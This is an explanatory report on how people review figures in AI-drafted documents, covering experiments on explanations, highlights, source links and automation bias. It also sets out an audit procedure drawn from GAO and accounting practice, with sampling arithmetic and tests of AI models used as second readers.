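The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. But people with explanations caught far fewer wrong answers, and made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a tool for reviewers. If people behaved the same way with a draft in which one figure in a hundred was wrong, those with explanations would miss most of the errors but still judge about 97% of the figures correctly, compared with 91% for those with the full article and 84% for those with passages.

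Passages made people more inclined to reject answers, including right ones. In the 100-figure draft, a reviewer with passages would reject about 16 correct figures, compared with 9 for a reviewer with the full article. That may be acceptable if rejecting a figure only means looking at it again.

Participants were about equally confident in all three groups, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5, so their confidence did not indicate the problem. People given explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that produced the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

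The explanations were also more one-sided than participants knew. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they prompted the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. A model instructed to look for errors might do less harm. The result is still relevant to a reviewer who asks an assistant to defend one of its own figures.

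Some of the wrong answers contained figures. One article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false version gave a 70% drop in predator sightings. The 70% was invented, and a reviewer can catch that by reading the right paragraph. Passages would probably help less with a misattributed figure, because a keyword search could easily return the paragraph the number came from.

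The results cover only people who looked at the material. Irons and colleagues dropped a participant's answers on an article if the participant hadn't opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. Reviewers who can skip the material may do worse.

### Answers that combine several parts of a text

The kind of support mattered most for complex answers. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers, such as a study's location, from lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple answers, but people with the full article judged lists and summaries significantly more accurately than people with explanations, who accepted many more answers.

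People given passages were also less accurate on these answers than people given the full article, but the difference could be due to chance. They rejected more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them.

Computed figures may have the same problem, though the experiment didn't test them. A growth rate needs two numbers and a total may need a dozen, possibly from different pages. A reviewer can't confirm the figure without seeing all the inputs, and an explanation that lists only a few could sound complete while leaving out a subsidiary's number.

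### Highlights that make an answer look sound

Highlighting can also lead reviewers to accept more wrong answers, even though it adds no argument. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and highlight the same facts in their worked answers. The researchers then asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with up to two minutes per answer. The questions were arithmetic and reading problems, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

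| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students decided about 15 seconds faster but judged wrong answers correctly only slightly more than half the time. Scores varied a lot between students. With roughly 30 students in each group, the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is larger than chance would usually produce, but the rise in accuracy on right answers is not.

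Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. At the rates in the table, they would do so if more than about 75% of the answers were right. But a reviewer checking a good draft needs to catch the few wrong answers, and highlights made people worse at that.

A highlight shows that the model used a fact from the question, but not that it used the fact correctly. Suppose a draft says that revenue rose 10.9% and highlights both 54.1 and 48.2 in the working. Both numbers match the table, so the growth rate looks well supported, even though the model divided by the wrong year's revenue.

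### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

Sources had a better effect in a larger experiment. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional AI answered each question and got half of them wrong. Its response could include an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. The researchers registered their design and analysis plan before collecting data.

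| Participants who agreed with Theta | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

The high agreement with wrong answers isn't typical, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The differences between columns are more informative. Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so they didn't just make people more suspicious. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers.

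Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened at least one source in only about 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, even those who opened a source usually stayed with the wrong answer. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Because people chose whether to click, the difference may not be due to clicking.

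Opening the links can't explain the whole improvement. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but ignored them still did slightly better than people who had none, who answered correctly 19.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues' data don't establish why.

The quality of the sources probably explains much of the difference from the highlighting study. Kim and colleagues found that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding that Theta was wrong. The highlights pointed only to facts the model had already used. The links in the SymGen experiment on basketball summaries had a similar weakness, because they led to the table entry containing the wrong number.

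The tasks also differed. Theta's users answered trivia questions and could rely on a hunch, while the CSIRO participants had the narrower task of checking an answer against a particular article, which is closer to reviewing a draft. But in both experiments, people judged wrong answers more accurately with outside evidence alone than with a model's explanation.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its own answers. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but most still accepted them. Only three explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers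 hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even over information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can cause omission errors, where a person misses something because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person gives up a correct judgment because the system suggested a wrong one. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) credits this distinction to earlier research.

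Software that checks figures could lead to both kinds of error. A reviewer might accept an incorrect $48.2 million because the checker had approved it, or change a correct 12.2% because the checker had flagged it. Most figures that a checker flags in a good draft are correct, so commission errors could add new mistakes.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%.

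The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these rates don't predict how radiologists would do with a real product. The experiment also compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI, and the two sets of mammograms may have differed in difficulty.

Experience seems to protect people more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a small experiment in which an AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as normal without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. An accountant checking familiar statements may be similarly hard to mislead, but none of these studies tested that.

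### What prompts people to check

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide, such as customer service chatbots. It distinguishes between doubting an answer (scepticism), checking it (verification) and acting on it (reliance). Most of the studies it reviews measured reliance but not scepticism or verification. The distinction matters for the CSIRO result because people with passages could have rejected answers out of doubt, without finding a specific error.

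General warnings seem to do little. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues cite, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail were more promising, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. For company filings, such a description might say that assistants often give one firm's shareholding as the whole group's, but nobody seems to have tested this. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how carefully people check numbers with how carefully they check other content.

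It also helps to make the evidence easy to open. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. People are much less likely to open references in ordinary chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), the highest rates for any system were about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Participants in an experiment about evidence probably check more than they would at work, so the screen layout may not explain the whole gap.

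Explanations made Warren and colleagues' participants less likely to look at all the evidence. Participants opened all of it 83% of the time without an explanation, but only 55% to 57% of the time with one. They still didn't accept significantly more wrong verdicts. They accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with one that justified the verdict, and 32.1% with one that described the AI's uncertainty. An explanation may do less harm when it appears beside the evidence than when it replaces the evidence, as it did in the CSIRO study.

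Numbers can also make evidence seem more trustworthy than it is. One of Warren and colleagues' participants usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the researchers had hidden its sources. A reviewer who sees two precise figures side by side may be reassured before checking whether the figures measure the same thing.

### Which designs have support

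Showing evidence without a verdict has the most direct support, from the CSIRO study. This approach has not been tested on misattributed figures, and a short passage may leave out something the reviewer needs. For a figure from a table, the evidence should at least include the column headings and the unit.

Supporting material can leave out the verdict and still show the working. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can quickly check a growth rate given its formula and two inputs. A paragraph on why the rate is reasonable adds reading and may not make the calculation easier to check.

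Theta's contradictory explanations and the red marks in Law and colleagues' experiment on shop data also give some support for showing conflicts. But the red marks were always right, and no study has tested how reviewers checking figures respond to marks that are sometimes wrong.

The evidence is more mixed for making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing, have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026), such measures can reduce over-acceptance without making people better at telling when to rely on the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026)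 reports that stricter versions have improved decisions but made the tools less pleasant to use.

Showing people the evidence before the AI's answer doesn't seem to make them better at checking later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of 552 adults who practised judging health claims. About a week later, those who had seen the evidence first were no better at judging new claims without AI than those who had seen the AI's answer first. The AI was always right during practice, so the study can't show whether the order helps people catch the AI's errors.

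The software could hide a number in the draft and ask the reviewer to find it in the source. Given "Revenue was ___ in 2025", the reviewer would enter 54.1, and the software would then reveal that the draft had 48.2. This would expose the conflict without requiring the software to interpret the sentence.

This method hasn't been tested on AI drafts, and the benefit could be small. In the trial of data extraction for systematic reviews, two people extracting the data separately made only slightly fewer errors than one person checking another's work using links. The method would also take longer than checking a figure already on the page, so a team might reserve it for the figures that matter most.

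## How should an organisation audit the figures in an AI draft?

Someone who didn't produce the draft should check every consequential figure and a random sample of the rest against their sources. Auditors worked like this long before AI, and most of the procedure below comes from their rules. Experiments on AI systems add some detail about where to look for errors.

### Referencing in US government audits

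The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019) describes how the agency checks its own reports. In a step called indexing, the team that wrote the draft links every sentence to its evidence. In the next step, called referencing, an analyst who didn't work on the report opens each link, judges whether the evidence is sufficient and credible, and passes or fails the sentence.

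GAO also writes the standards for other government auditors. Its *Report Content* says that key figures in an accurate report are traceable to the evidence. It recommends referencing as one way to achieve this but doesn't require it. Some agencies have their own detailed rules for referencing.

The *Independent Reference Review Checklist and Certification* (2011) of the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audits the Pentagon's suppliers, requires a reviewer who neither worked on the audit nor reports directly to its supervisor. The reviewer verifies the facts and arithmetic, lists every deficiency, and doesn't sign until the audit team has responded. If they still disagree, the dispute goes to more senior managers. The reviewer also has to look at any significant change made after the review. AI drafts need the same rule, because an assistant asked to shorten a summary may retype numbers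 that a person has already checked.

The Air Force Audit Agency's *Audit Service Execution* (2023) requires the referencer to be a qualified auditor and specifies which supervisor settles disputes. Nobody may change the evidence once the team has archived it, and any evidence that arrives later goes in a separate file.

The person who prompted the assistant and edited the result counts as an author of an AI draft, so somebody else should check the figures against their sources. The checker needs the original documents. DCAA's reviewers check reports against the auditors' working papers and go back to source documents "where appropriate", but an assistant's notes are a poor substitute for working papers because the assistant may have misread the number when taking them.

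These rules set out what auditors have to do, and they don't provide a measure of how many wrong figures referencing catches.

### Tying figures to company records

Accountants have a similar practice, called tying out, in which they match a figure to its source record. When a company sells shares or bonds, the banks handling the sale usually ask its accountants for a "comfort letter" about numbers in the offering document. According to Mayer Brown's *Top 10 Practice Tips Comfort Letters* (2023), the letter helps the banks show that they investigated the company properly, which they may need to prove if the document contains a misstatement.

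The banks' lawyers often start by circling the figures they want the accountants to cover, according to a 2023 training handout from PLI, a legal education body. The accountants put tickmarks next to the figures they can support. One kind of tickmark, described in AICPA's *Comfort Letter Procedures* (2005), means they matched a fourth-quarter or full-year figure to the company's accounting records. The lawyers then identify any circled figures without a tickmark, so everyone knows the accountants haven't covered them.

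The letter also has to explain what the accountants did. Under *AS 6101*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, accountants can use vague words such as "check", "test" or "reconcile" in these letters only if they describe the procedure. An organisation should apply the same rule to AI drafts. "Checked" could mean that someone searched the source for the digits, which would wrongly approve $48.2 million as the revenue for 2025. It is much harder to write "matched to the revenue row, 2025 column, in millions of dollars" about the wrong number.

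### A procedure for an AI draft

Suppose an assistant has drafted a company report containing 400 figures. The table lists seven steps for auditing it and the main reason for each.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the sources | audit practice |
| 2. List every figure | audit practice |
| 3. Rank the figures by consequence | judgement, and the sampling arithmetic below |
| 4. Check value and binding separately | experiments: most of AI agents' wrong figures had the right digits |
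| 5. Recompute computed figures | experiments: models make arithmetic errors and choose wrong inputs |
| 6. Send unresolved figures to a person | experiments: many figures that software can't confirm are sound |
| 7. Log corrections and recheck changes | audit practice |

The experiments support individual steps, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on AI drafts.

Before checking starts, the organisation should save the exact version of every document and database extract that the draft relies on. It should also save any pages that define terms or units, since the note on whether a value is in dollars or thousands of dollars may be in a different document. If a company later restates its results, the organisation should keep both versions.

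The organisation should list every figure in the draft and give each appearance its own row, even if the number is repeated, because the draft might correctly call $54.1 million revenue on page 2 and then call it profit on page 9. The list should include figures in charts and footnotes, and those written as words, such as "doubled" or "a third of staff". Each row needs the draft's wording, the five parts of the binding, the figure's place in the source and any formula. Software can make the first list, but someone should compare it with the draft because extraction programs miss some figures.

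The list should also include figures that the report ought to contain but doesn't, such as a large loss. Similarly, a PCAOB standard requires company auditors to test the supplementary information that accompanies financial statements for completeness as well as accuracy.

**The organisation should rank the figures by consequence.** A figure is consequential if an error in it could change a decision, break a legal duty or hurt someone, or if many other figures depend on it. An error in 2025 revenue, for instance, would also make the growth rate and the profit margin wrong. Totals for a group of companies also count as consequential, because the AI agents that Zhu and colleagues tested did worst on group holdings. In this example, 25 of the 400 figures qualify.

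Auditors should check both that each number matches the source and that it describes the same thing there. They should first use the draft's description to find the figure in the source, then compare the numbers, and record the results of the two checks separately. They should also check that a figure the draft calls a rise isn't a fall.

The organisation should recalculate computed figures in a spreadsheet or with code, using inputs from the source and a formula worked out from the draft's wording. Rerunning the assistant's own formula would repeat any mistake in it.

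The organisation should send unresolved figures to someone who knows the subject and can find the source, reword the claim or delete it. It should also decide in advance, as the audit agencies do, who settles disagreements between that person and the draft's author. Nobody should change a figure only because software failed to confirm it.

The organisation should **log each correction**, recording the old figure, the new one, the cause of the error and the check that found it. The cause often points to other errors. If the assistant misread a column heading, for example, every figure it took from that column needs rechecking. Guidance in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2025) requires audit organisations to investigate the underlying causes of weaknesses in their quality systems and evaluate whether their remedies worked. Similarly, if an assistant keeps giving one subsidiary's number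 as the group total, the team should change the assistant's instructions or data and check whether the error recurs in the next draft.

### What a clean sample shows

At two minutes per figure, checking all 400 would take more than 13 hours, so the team may want to sample. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 figures at random and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the figures is wrong, the chance of such a clean sample is about

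(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If 5% of the 400 figures are wrong (20 figures), the chance that a sample of 60 contains no errors is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 therefore gives 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the figures are wrong. After *n* clean checks, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

The exact limit is slightly lower, at 18 figures, because the reviewer is drawing from a list of only 400. Larger samples lower it further:

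| Figures checked, all correct | Most that could still be wrong, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 18 |
| 120 | 8 |
| 180 | 4 |
| 380 | 0 |

The limit isn't an estimate of how many figures are wrong, and a good draft may have none. But ruling out even one error by sampling takes almost as much work as checking every figure.

The calculation works whether the errors are scattered or clustered, as long as the reviewer draws individual figures at random from the full list. Checking every figure on a few pages doesn't give the same limit. The reviewer also has to recognise the wrong figures in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 70% of them, the limit of 20 rises to about 29 (20 / 0.7).

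If one of the 60 figures is wrong, the exact limit rises from 18 to 28. The error still counts against the sample after that figure is corrected. The reviewer should find the cause, check the other figures it could have affected, and then draw a new sample from those that nobody has checked.

Sampling is a poor way to protect the figures that matter most. A random sample of 60 of the 400 figures has an 85% chance of missing the headline revenue number. The limit also counts an error in that number the same as one in a minor footnote. The team should therefore check all 25 consequential figures and sample from the other 375. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, there could still be up to about 19 errors, all among the less important figures.

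Whoever signs off the draft should describe the sample of figures that was checked. Under GAO's standards, auditors whose findings depend significantly on a sample have to explain its design and whether the results apply to the whole population. If reviewers checked all 25 key figures and 60 of the other 375, chosen at random, the person signing off should state those numbers, because it would be false to write that all the figures were verified.

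### Estimating the errors that remain

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a copy of the draft. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 9 real errors. They found 70% of the planted errors. If they also found 70% of the real ones, the number of real errors was

9 / 0.7 ≈ 13

so about 4 remain.

This estimate is rough because only 20 errors were planted. Finding 14 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of about 48% to 85%, which would mean about 2 to 10 errors remain.

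The bigger problem is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Swapping two digits is a convenient way to plant an error, but AI agents seldom miscopy digits. Suppose half the planted errors were miscopied figures and half were misattributed, and that the reviewers did much better on the miscopied ones:

| Type of error | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real errors | Estimated remaining |
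|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopied | 9 of 10 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Misattributed | 5 of 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The totals are the same as before (14 planted errors and 9 real ones), but the estimate of remaining errors rises from 4 to about 6. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests a similar correction for research papers. If reviewers catch a tenth of some type of error, there are probably about ten times as many as they found. The method fails for any type where nobody catches a planted error, because it would require dividing by zero.

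The best planted errors are copies of the assistant's own past mistakes, which is another reason to keep a log. They might include last year's figure, one subsidiary's number in place of the group total, or a value in thousands that the draft gives in dollars. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual, which would make the estimate too optimistic. Afterwards, the team should make corrections in the original file so that no planted error reaches the published report.

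In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-5-based checker that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers. They planted 90 errors in copies of five papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. They also reviewed 316 of its warnings about other published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

When the researchers ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes in each. Adjusting for false alarms and missed errors gives about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.6). This figure is rough because the researchers made up the planted errors and confirmed warnings only in papers where the checker had reported at least one serious mistake.

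### AI models as second readers

A model can read a draft in minutes for very little money, so it makes sense to use one as an extra reader. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems in March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, for about 30 cents per paper, while a commercial review tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30.

Together, the systems found 93 errors, because different systems missed different ones. Running the same model again didn't find any more, so a second model is a better use of money than a second run. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

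Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper (512 across the ten papers), of which only about seven can have been about planted errors. Many of the others may have been right, since the original papers had flaws too, but somebody would still have to read them all. Pooling several systems would produce an even longer list. The planted errors covered the whole of experimental psychology, including research design and causal claims, so 71% isn't a detection rate for figures alone.

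*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and reports the results by type of error. Two of the types are relevant to figures. Numerical errors included swapped digits and percentages that added up to more than 100. Citation errors misstated what another paper had found, sometimes by changing a number.

| Share of planted errors found | Numerical, astrophysics | Citation, astrophysics | Numerical, machine learning | Citation, machine learning |
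|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 79.5% | 18.2% | 91.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, one-sentence request | 42.2% | 8.9% | 42.2% | 15.6% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 91.1% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 46.7% | 91.1% | 53.3% |

Researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on astrophysics papers with two sets of instructions, keeping the model and tools the same. When asked only to write a referee's report, it read each paper and replied without running any code. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and found about twice as many numerical errors. An organisation should therefore tell a model exactly what to check, not just ask it to review the draft.

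The citation results are more relevant to misattributed figures, because confirming a citation can mean opening another document. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did in the astrophysics tests. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, always reads them, and it found far more citation errors in astrophysics than any other system. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training data covered that literature well. A company's internal accounts won't be in any model's training data, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide. But even with the cited papers, Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics.

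False alarms were fairly rare in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. For most systems, fewer than 10% of warnings were clearly false, and Skepthical's rates were 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. However, AI models did most of the scoring, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. Newer models may do better than those in either test.

Many of the planted numerical errors contradicted something else in the same paper, so the high scores for numerical errors don't show that a model can find a wrong figure that fits the rest of the draft. Suppose a company report gives 2025 revenue as $48.2 million throughout, operating profit as $6.1 million, and the profit margin as 12.7%. These figures agree, because 6.1 / 48.2 is 12.7%. But $48.2 million was the revenue for 2024, and the real margin for 2025 was 11.3%. Neither a person nor a model could discover this by rereading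 the report, so a second reader needs the frozen sources as well as the draft.
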